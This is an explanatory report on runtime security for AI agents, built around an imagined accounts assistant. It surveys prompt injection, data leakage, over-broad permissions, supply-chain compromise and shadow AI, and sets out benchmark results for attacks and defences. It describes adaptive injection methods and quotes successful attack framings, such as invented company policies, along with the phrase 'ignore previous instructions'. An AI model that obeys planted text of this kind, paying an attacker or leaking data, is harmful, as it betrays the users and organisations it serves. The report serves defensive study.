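# Runtime security for AI systems: prompt injection, data leakage, agent permissions, supply chain and shadow AI

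## What is runtime security for AI systems?

Runtime security for AI systems is the set of controls that inspect, limit or stop an AI system while it is operating. Examples include a program that checks incoming email for planted instructions and a rule that refuses payments above a fixed sum. Runtime security does not include testing a model or reviewing its code before launch. TechTarget's *What CISOs should know about AI runtime security*, a briefing for heads of corporate security by the analyst John Burke, likewise distinguishes watching and controlling a system as it runs from securing it only during development and deployment.

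Runtime security matters more now that organisations connect language models to other software. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the immediate result is text that a person can ignore. If the same model has access to a mailbox and a payment system, it can send money to the wrong account before anyone reads its output.

### One request, step by step

These systems are built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. An LLM cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An agent is an LLM connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can take several actions towards a goal. Ordinary software around the LLM, called the harness, assembles the model's input, calls the model, reads its output and runs the tools.

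An imaginary accounts assistant at a manufacturing firm can read the mailbox suppliers write to, look up invoices in the finance system, send email and start payments. An employee asks it to pay the October invoice from Harlow Packaging if the invoice matches the order.

The harness first builds the context window, which is all the text the model receives at one step. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and the employee's request. The model's first output is a tool call (a structured request for other software to do something) to search the mailbox for messages from Harlow. The harness runs the search, adds the email it finds to the context window and calls the model again on the longer text. The second output is a call to look up the invoice, and the third is a call to start a payment of £4,180 to a particular account. The fourth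 contains no tool call, only a message to the employee that the payment is under way, and the loop ends.

The third step is the most concerning because the account number may have come from either the finance system or the supplier's email, and the model received both as one continuous text.

*Agentao* (2026), a design for a harness of this kind, describes the loop as an algorithm that checks tool calls. If the model's output contains no tool calls, the harness returns the final response. Otherwise, it puts the proposed calls into a standard form, answers any malformed call with an error message in the context window, and compares the rest with its permission rules. Each rule tests the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the run, and specifies one of three outcomes: allow, prompt or deny. The harness records every decision and limits the number of rounds so that the loop can't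 run indefinitely. For the accounts assistant, such rules might allow every invoice lookup, ask a person about every payment and deny any email to an address outside the supplier list.

### Where a control can intervene

An enforcement point is a place in a running system where software can allow, change or refuse a request. The Harlow request passes through five of them and leaves a record in the log, which is a sixth enforcement point only in a loose sense.

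| Point | What is visible there | What a control can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The employee's request and identity | A request outside the assistant's job, or from someone with no business making it |
| Retrieved content | The supplier's email or the invoice record, before it enters the context window | A message with planted instructions, or a document too sensitive for the task |
| Model output | The model's response, before anyone receives it or software acts on it | An answer that contains another supplier's bank details |
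| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments: payee, account, amount | A payment to an account that is not on file |
| Network connection | The destination, and which program opened the connection | Traffic to any address outside an approved list |
| Log | A record of the other five | Nothing directly, though an alert can lead to a halt or the loss of credentials |

Commercial products divide the path in much the same way. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers checks on user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output, using classification models to flag problems. The two tool checks are still in preview. Guardrails, as vendors call these filters, attach to models and agents separately, and an agent's guardrail completely overrides the one on its underlying model. If a team gives its agent a guardrail with no controls for tool calls, those calls are not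 scanned, however strict the model's settings are.

The Agent Control Specification is an open format from Microsoft for writing such checks once and using them in different agent frameworks. It defines eight points where checks can run, with separate points for the user's message and the full context sent to the model, and adds checks when an agent starts up and shuts down. A policy can return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. In the worked example, which is similar to the accounts assistant, an email agent must not write to outsiders, so a rule reads the recipient's address just before the send-email tool runs and denies the call if the address is external. OpenAI provides comparable checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls in its developer tools, and recommends pausing for human approval before an action with side effects, such as a cancellation or a shell command.

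How well a control can judge a request depends on the information that comes with it. A filter that receives only a piece of text can't tell which tool is about to run or what the agent read earlier. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a credential for Slack, the workplace messaging service. Posting a meeting summary is harmless unless the agent has already read a confidential document. Microsoft's specification therefore gives the policy a snapshot of the session, which can include earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data so far and any approvals. With that information, a rule for the accounts assistant could allow outgoing email but block it once a payroll file has entered the context window.

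None of these product lists includes the network connection, and that omission can leave some of an agent's actions unchecked. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines the routes by which an agent's actions take effect and which of them a control in a given position can check. A gateway between the harness and its tools can inspect the whole request, including the payee and the amount. But the harness can also start a tool as a local program, and code that the agent runs can open its own internet connection, without going through the gateway. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel, the layer through which programs reach files and the network, detects nearly everything the agent's processes do, but it doesn't record message content. Its records would show a connection to the bank's server but not that the payee was new. Each position provides information that the other misses,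 and Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers. They also caution that "checked" in their measurements means only that an action crossed an enforcement point, and the rule applied there may still be a bad one.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity. This could include the model's full input and output and every tool call. He reasons that an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack.

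### How earlier controls differ

Organisations also protect AI systems by training the model, testing it before release, reviewing the code, scanning the components and writing policies. All of this work is complete before the Harlow email arrives.

Developers can train a model to give its standing instructions priority over anything that looks like an instruction in a retrieved document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) accepts that such training demonstrably lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorised actions, and treats it as a useful first layer. The paper considers it insufficient on its own because compliance remains probabilistic and training leaves no evidence that anyone made a policy decision about a particular call. The system prompt has a similar weakness. It is not a runtime control, even though it is present at runtime. A line such as "never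 pay a new account" sits in the same stream of text as the supplier's email, so it can influence the model's output but cannot block a payment.

For ordinary software, the earlier controls are well established. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes static analysis, which scans code for common flaws and for libraries with known vulnerabilities. It also includes manual code review and penetration testing, in which assessors try to get round a system's protections. All of these are worth doing for the accounts assistant. A reviewer might notice that the payment tool accepts any account number, and a tester could send the assistant forged invoices. But the tester can try only the forgeries they think of, and an attacker may later write a different one. Conventional code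 scanners also will not detect a corrupted prompt file, as TechTarget points out.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that LLM-based agents may behave differently during evaluation. If they do, a clean test result is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in use than it would be for a payroll program.

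A written policy is addressed to people. "Payments to a new account need a phone call to the supplier" has no effect on the accounts assistant until somebody turns it into a rule that software applies to each payment the assistant tries to make. The policy then becomes a runtime control, even if a person wrote it months before. Written policies and runtime controls are therefore less separate than the terms suggest, and the difference is when the check happens. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent whose permissions the organisation checked only at start-up. The original decision may have been sound, but after an attacker took over a third-party scheduling component, the agent kept acting on its stored authorisations and reached account-management functions that should have required a fresh check every time.

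### The five risks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Indirect prompt injection arrives in content the system reads, and it can work because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. For the accounts assistant, it could be a line of white text in an emailed invoice stating that Harlow has changed banks and that the payment should go to a new account.

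Data leakage means that confidential information reaches someone who should not have it, and it can happen without an attacker. The assistant might answer a supplier's query about a late payment and include another supplier's prices because they were also in the context window.

An agent has excessive permissions when it can do more than its task requires. If the assistant only needs to prepare payments for approval but its credential also lets it release them, any error or attack can lead to payments being released without approval. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gains all of that access and approves payments, and the audit records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

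The fourth risk is a compromised component in the supply chain. An agent is built from other people's work, including the model, software packages and connectors that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for linking AI applications to external tools and data. A compromised invoice-lookup connector could return false bank details or quietly copy each record to an outside server.

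Shadow AI is the use of AI tools or agents for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. An accounts clerk who finds the official assistant slow might paste a month of invoices into a personal chatbot account. The invoices would then have left the company even if every control on the official assistant was working properly.

These risks combine easily. The hidden line in the invoice does serious damage only if the assistant has permission to pay a new account, which is a reason to limit permissions even when the filters on incoming email are good. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so they would probably object to using an accounts assistant to start payments at all.

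### Where the idea comes from

Runtime protection is older than language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Growth of Runtime Application Self Protection* dates runtime application self-protection (RASP) to 2012 and credits the name to Joseph Feiman of the research firm Gartner. Gartner's *Runtime application self-protection (RASP)* defines it as technology built or linked into an application or its runtime environment that can control the application's execution and stop attacks in real time. NIST contrasts it with a firewall, which has only network information. RASP can use information about what the program is doing at that moment, and it can respond by ending a user's session or shutting the program down.

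RASP clearly resembles a check inside an agent's harness, but it defended against attacks that exploit software flaws. A misled accounts assistant may exploit no such flaw, because it can call the payment tool exactly as the developers intended but with the wrong account number.

A related practice for general computing workloads works one layer down, at the operating system. Tools such as Falco and Tetragon use the system's kernel to record what every process on a machine does. Toyoda and colleagues count these tools among the ways to observe an agent from outside.

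The other ancestor is zero trust, a security approach in which nobody gains access merely by being inside the company network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020, splits the handling of each request between a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. The decision point contains the policy engine, which checks the request against the organisation's rules and grants or denies it. The enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection to the resource. In the accounts assistant, a policy engine outside the model would hold the rule about new accounts, and a gateway in front of the payment system would block any request the engine denied. The model is on the requester's side, so the policy engine would check its output like any other request.

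NIST compares the arrangement to an airport. Passengers go through a checkpoint and then wait near the gates, where everyone is trusted to the level of that last check. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to what happens beyond it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible and the check should be as close as possible to whatever needs protecting. For the accounts assistant, this is a reason to check each payment, since a login check in the morning is little evidence that an email arriving in the afternoon is safe.

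Microsoft argues that traditional access control cannot describe an agent whose credential is safe at one moment and risky the next. That is a fair criticism of a fixed list of who may open what, but less so of zero trust, since NIST already wanted access decisions to consider a requester's observed behaviour and explicitly included requesters that are not people. For an agent, everything it has read since the task began is also relevant to those decisions.

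Security vendors and some analysts and practitioners now argue that controls should move to runtime, because policies and access lists cannot stop an agent once it has begun an unwanted action. The security company CrowdStrike used this argument to support its product Falcon Guardian, which it announced in September 2026, according to The Quantum Space's *AI security moves from policy to runtime control* (2026).

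## Why can prompt injection not be trained away or filtered out?

Neither training a model to ignore planted instructions nor filtering them out before the model reads them is guaranteed to work, because of the way a language model handles text. Developers have pursued both since the term "prompt injection" appeared in 2022, and both have improved. Organisations would need fewer runtime controls if either were reliable.

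An attacker could extend the hidden line in the Harlow invoice, which gives a new bank account, to add that the finance system is out of date. An employee who opens the invoice would see nothing odd, but the harness extracts the text without its colour and adds it to the context window. The model calculates its next token from everything there. When its output reaches the account number in the payment call, the digits from the finance system and those from the email are both plausible continuations. If the planted line makes the email's digits more likely, the harness receives a well-formed call to pay the attacker.

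Harnesses usually put separators between the system prompt, the request and the tool results, but a planted line can imitate these separators because they are also text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, traces the weakness to a lack of privilege isolation. An agent holds trusted and untrusted inputs in one context, whereas a conventional program can receive them through separate interfaces. The review also describes a competition for attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one, and a planted instruction can draw that weight away from the system prompt.

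### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is an older attack that looks similar to prompt injection, and engineers solved it. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site pastes whatever a visitor types into a form straight into an SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever it contains, and doesn't run it.

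David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that it is dangerous to expect prompt injection to have the same remedy as SQL injection. A database engine can keep the instructions it executes separate from the data it stores. An LLM processes all its input the same way, by predicting the next token. In his example, a recruitment system asks an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, so the data becomes an instruction. Developers can try to detect such lines, mark the CV as data or train the model to prefer the recruiter's instructions, but each method adds a distinction between instructions and data that LLMs don't have built in. He therefore sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fix SQL injection.

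He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose a shared program is allowed to write to a company's billing file, but its users aren't. A user asks it to save some output to the billing file, and the program overwrites the bills. Programmers can fix this by making the program check the user's permissions before it writes. The accounts assistant is a deputy too, since the person impersonating Harlow can't start a payment but the assistant can. The same fix is much harder here, because the model's payment call has no reliable record of whose words produced it.

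For planning purposes, David C treats a successful injection as giving the attacker direct access to the assistant's tools. If an organisation could not tolerate the worst outcome of that access, an LLM may be a poor choice for the job. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. It peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

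His argument shows that nothing in the model's structure guarantees it will resist prompt injection. The argument does not establish how often attacks succeed, and a model might fail so rarely that some organisations would accept the risk.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave part of the problem, because agents often have to act on what they read. An assistant that handles invoices, for example, has to take the amount, the due date and sometimes the bank account from the supplier's document. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks for a hotel recommendation and a hotel listing that makes the model always choose that hotel. The agent does the user's task but gives a corrupted answer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes a related point about noninterference, a strict security property which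 requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data, whatever the outsider sends. A calendar assistant violates this property whenever it correctly answers a meeting request with the user's free times.

Wang and colleagues found that most benchmarks mainly use tasks that the user's request specifies completely, which inflates the scores of any defence that discards outside content.

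### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack channel, a travel agency and a bank, each with invented records and working tools. The banking part closely resembles the accounts assistant. In one user task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, so 16 banking tasks and 9 goals make 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases across the four settings, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a current total of over 900.

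The attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email, and where the agent will read it during its task. When the run ends, ordinary code checks the simulated bank or mailbox to see whether the money went to the attacker and whether the agent paid the bill. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use an LLM as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. Their attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. They also count how many user tasks the agent completes, since an agent that did nothing would score perfectly on security.

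The standard attack was a note, presented as an important message, that told the agent to do the attacker's task before the original one. Against GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it addressed both the user and the model by the right name. With either name wrong, the rate fell below 24%. Attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled so much of what the agent read there. One attacker goal in the travel setting never succeeded, because it required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one of the two. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed to complete the attacker's task even after starting it.

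A low score on these cases is weak evidence that a defence works. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a defence that stops any specific attack but fails against others is extremely easy to build, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. Dongol makes the more general point that a benchmark of known attacks can't show that every attack will fail.

### Attacks designed against the defence

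An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, typically after testing them against a fixed list of attacks or a weak automated attack.

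The team used four attack methods, all of which repeatedly propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to find token swaps that make the desired output more probable. The team considers them unreliable and used them on only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacking LLM writes a text, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then adjusts its weights towards whatever worked. In the search attack, an LLM rewrites promising earlier attempts using comments from a second model, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth method was an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

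These attackers had a lot of help. An outsider who emails the accounts assistant cannot see its reasoning or a filter's confidence score, but could practise on their own copy of the same commercial product. Nasr and colleagues defend the generous conditions as standard in security research, where a defence should hold even if the attacker knows its design and has plenty of computing power.

### Four kinds of defence

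The simplest defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. In AgentDojo's version, the markers go around tool results and the prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks against these defences. The search attack raised the rate to 95% or more for both. One successful text claimed that company policy required a credential check before the user's request could go ahead, and listed the attacker's goal as the steps of that check. Repeating the request doesn't help here, because the text presents those steps as part of fulfilling it.

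The team also tested RPO, an automatically optimised prompt that defends against jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to break its developer's rules. The reinforcement learning attack beat RPO 98% of the time, and the gradient attack beat it 96% of the time.

The second approach is to train the model on examples that contain planted instructions, adjusting its weights until it responds to the real request instead. For the accounts assistant, developers could use thousands of invoices with false bank details and set the correct payment as the target output. MetaSecAlign, a model trained in this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but 96% against the search attack. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case the team tried, often against text that imitated a system message. Circuit Breakers, which targets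 jailbreaks, also failed in 100% of cases. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Only training that kept generating new, optimised attacks produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it had used.

A filter leaves the main model unchanged. It is usually a much smaller language model that developers have trained on harmless texts and known attacks. It scores each piece of text, and if the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text or stops the agent. When the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack beat Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor in at least 90% of cases, and PIGuard in 71%.

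One text that passed the Protect AI filter was a note that a new company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a particular temporary file. The wording is not suspicious. Whether the note is an attack depends on whether the company has such a policy, which the filter has no information about. The accounts assistant has the same problem, because genuine suppliers also write to say they have changed banks. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

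Some systems use a general-purpose LLM as the judge instead of a small classifier. It can consider more context, such as the user's request and the proposed payment, but it also has to read the attacker's text and may follow it. Attackers have already tried this. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March the company found scripts on its Workers platform, which runs customers' code, with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems. Nasr and colleagues found automatic raters unreliable and checked their successful attacks by hand.

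The last kind of defence checks for an injection's effect using a secret the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the untrusted text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has presumably changed its behaviour. The reinforcement-learning attack evaded this defence in every case by subtly redefining the task without changing the form of the output.

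MELON runs the agent twice. The second run has the same tool results, but a harmless request to summarise them replaces the user's request. If the accounts assistant still tries to pay the new account when its only job is to summarise an email, the email must have caused the payment. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about how MELON worked. With that information, the attacking model soon wrote an instruction telling the agent to ignore the planted request if it was only summarising a file, and the success rate rose to 95%.

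The table gives results from Nasr and colleagues for seven defences on AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A search attack counts as successful on a case if it finds at least one working text within 800 queries.

| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
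| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard is relatively strong, but with it in place the agent completed 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and gave less protection. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues also found that a detector produced so many false alarms that it badly reduced the agent's usefulness. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their modest advantage if somebody tuned them to an acceptable number of false alarms.

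GPT-5 Mini is the exception. No fixed attack worked on it, and Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate to 47%. The team believes a bigger budget would have raised attack success on this model too, but did not test this.

Human participants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attack attempted, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people may have tried a scenario that the search attempted once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most human attempts failed. In the MELON challenge on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions worked, compared with 11.1% when the model had no defence. MELON therefore seems to have meant that attacks took far more work, although participants still produced 69 successful injections against it overall.

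Nasr and colleagues still see filters as a limited part of a wider defence, because they are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their AgentDojo tests left out two things that matter for the accounts assistant. The team skipped the banking tasks, which it considered less realistic for today's agents. It also skipped designs such as CaMeL that fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Those designs restrict what an agent can do, so they are not evidence that a model can recognise an attack.

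Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Text filters were fast but failed against sophisticated attacks. Controls on the agent's actions enforced firmer limits, but some took up to three times the computation and others blocked actions so early that the agent could not do complex work.

### False alarms and repeated attempts

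A filter that performs well in tests can still be hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 emails and documents, 10 of which contain an attack. A filter that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would catch 9 of the attacks but also flag about 10,000 harmless texts, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

If each alarm stops a task, the company loses about 10,000 legitimate tasks to block nine attacks. If a person reviews each alarm for a minute, the work takes about 167 hours, and after a thousand false alarms the reviewer could easily approve a real attack. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, but raising the threshold to do so usually makes the filter miss more attacks.

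An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The software developer Simon Willison argued in January 2025 that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless in security, because an adversary will look for the remaining 1% and needs only one success. Anthropic described a 1% success rate measured on its browser agent as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

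Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overstates the risk from a long series of attempts on one target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 and found attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula would predict about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The gap at a hundred attempts is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Even so, the risk from repeated attempts is far higher than the single-attempt rate suggests.

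If an attacker has to send the accounts assistant dozens of forged invoices before one works, those emails leave a record, and the company can block the sender after the first few. Blocking senders helps less against an attacker who sends one forged invoice to each of a thousand companies.

### How well current models resist

Models have become considerably harder to attack since these studies. Anthropic published a system card, a safety report that accompanies a model, for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol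 was at 20.0%, barely better than GPT-5.5 at 20.8%.

Anthropic developed this benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. It contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older test on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Opus 4.5's 4.7% comes from earlier testing, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.2%. The Opus 4.8 result is directly comparable, and the attack success rate within 15 attempts has fallen by more than half since that model.

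Testing against a collection of 1,130 attacks only measures resistance to known attacks. GPT-5 Mini also resisted the fixed attack used by Nasr and colleagues every time, but when they searched for other attacks, they got through in 75% of cases.

Results also depend on what the agent is operating. For browser agents, Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios in its own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Results for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied widely by task. According to system card figures tabulated by the blog SuperAlign, attacks on coding tasks never succeeded, but when the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt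 rate only to 57.1%. The Decoder's article also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

In figures OpenAI updated on 3 August 2026, its automated attacker, GPT-Red, beat GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded much more often, averaging 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another GPT-5.6 model. These are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the odds of a breach at a customer's company. In its safety overview for the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims a significant gain over Sol against jailbreaks, but that is a different measure from resistance to a planted email.

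Sol's 3.77% in OpenAI's tests and 20.0% on the benchmark in Anthropic's system card are compatible, because the attacks differ and the higher figure allows 15 attempts. But a buyer's impression of the model would depend heavily on which figure they saw. VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed by spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for four kinds of agent work and showed how the rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, connectors to outside services, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini. Independent researchers have begun to test models side by side. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo settings under identical rules, to examine whether comparisons between models hold when the conditions change.

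The choice of model now matters for the accounts assistant. On these figures, a planted line in an invoice is much less likely to work on Opus 5 than it was on GPT-4o two years earlier. But the company still can't tell which invoice will carry an attack that works, and in a payment system a single one can be costly.

### Attacks found in the wild

The people who plant instructions on the public web have mostly lacked the skill and persistence of laboratory attackers. In April 2026, Google published a study that looked for injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its analysts first searched for popular injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. These extra steps were necessary because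 a simple search mostly produced false alarms, including research papers and blog posts about prompt injection.

Many of the genuine injections Google found were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone of voice. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Many sites told AI agents not to crawl them, and one tried to lure agents to a page that streams text endlessly. Google also found a few unsophisticated attempts to steal data, and some commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, which it thought were unlikely to succeed. It did not find significant use of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025. Filters are most useful against simple attacks like these.

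Google's detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google does not give the underlying count. It expects attacks to increase in number and sophistication as agents become more valuable targets and attackers use their own agents to cut costs.

The study probably misses the more careful attackers. A search that starts from popular phrases will miss injections with unusual wording, such as the invented policy that got past the Protect AI filter. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, anything behind a login, and private email. EchoLeak, a data-leak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, relied on email, and a forged invoice from Harlow would arrive the same way.

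## Can rules enforced outside the model stop a misled agent?

A payment system that pays only accounts in the supplier register will refuse the one in the forged Harlow invoice, however the attacker words the email. The model may still follow the planted instruction, but its output is only a request, and ordinary software decides whether to carry it out. Such rules work well against harms that someone can define precisely in advance. They also block some legitimate work and do little about harm that involves no forbidden action.

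### What a monitor can enforce

Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor if it meets three conditions from a 1972 report that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. Every action must pass through the check, the program it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify. The harness around the accounts assistant meets the first condition only if the agent has no other route to its tools, such as code that opens its own connection to the bank.

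Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce by watching the steps of a single run and stopping it if the next step would break the rule. The monitor has no information about what the program would have done in other circumstances, so it can enforce a rule only if one run is enough to decide whether the program broke it. A violation must also become visible after a finite number of steps, and it must be impossible for later steps to repair it.

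The rule "Never pay an unregistered account" meets these conditions. The monitor compares each proposed payment with the register, and a payment to an unregistered account breaks the rule whatever the agent does next. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" does not meet them because the agent might still pay an overdue invoice later, so no finite run can prove a violation.

The rule "No secret influences what the assistant sends" fails for a different reason, because a monitor watching one run cannot check it. Suppose the assistant has read the payroll file and then emails Harlow that its payment will arrive on Friday. To find out whether the payroll influenced the email, someone would have to repeat the run with different salaries and compare the results. If the second email gave Thursday, the date would carry information about the salaries, even though neither email mentions them. The rule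 is a form of noninterference, the strict property that Dongol applied to prompt injection.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as blocking all outgoing email once the payroll file has entered the context window, which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. Information-flow tracking allows a narrower rule. Software labels each piece of data and carries the label along whenever a program copies or combines the data, so the monitor can block only the messages that may depend on the payroll file. This is difficult with language models because any token a model produces may depend on everything in its context window. A cautious tracker therefore has to label almost everything the model writes after reading one sensitive file.

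### A payment rule for the accounts assistant

Suppose a policy engine between the assistant's harness and the payment system enforces one rule: a payment may go only to the payee's account in the supplier register. The employee asks the assistant to pay the October invoice. The assistant reads the email, the hidden line enters the context window, and the model proposes paying £4,180 to Harlow Packaging at the new account.

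The harness sends this call to the policy engine before anything reaches the bank. The engine looks up Harlow in the register without relying on anything the model has written, finds a different account, and denies the call. The harness adds the refusal and the reason to the context window, and the model can either propose the registered account or tell the employee about the discrepancy.

That decision doesn't depend on the attacker's phrasing, because rewording an invoice doesn't change which accounts are in the register. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used against filters worked because each new wording could change the filter's score.

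The rule depends on who can edit the register. If the assistant can update supplier records, the attacker can plant two instructions, one to change Harlow's account and one to pay it, and the payment will pass the check. The company needs a second rule for changes to the register.

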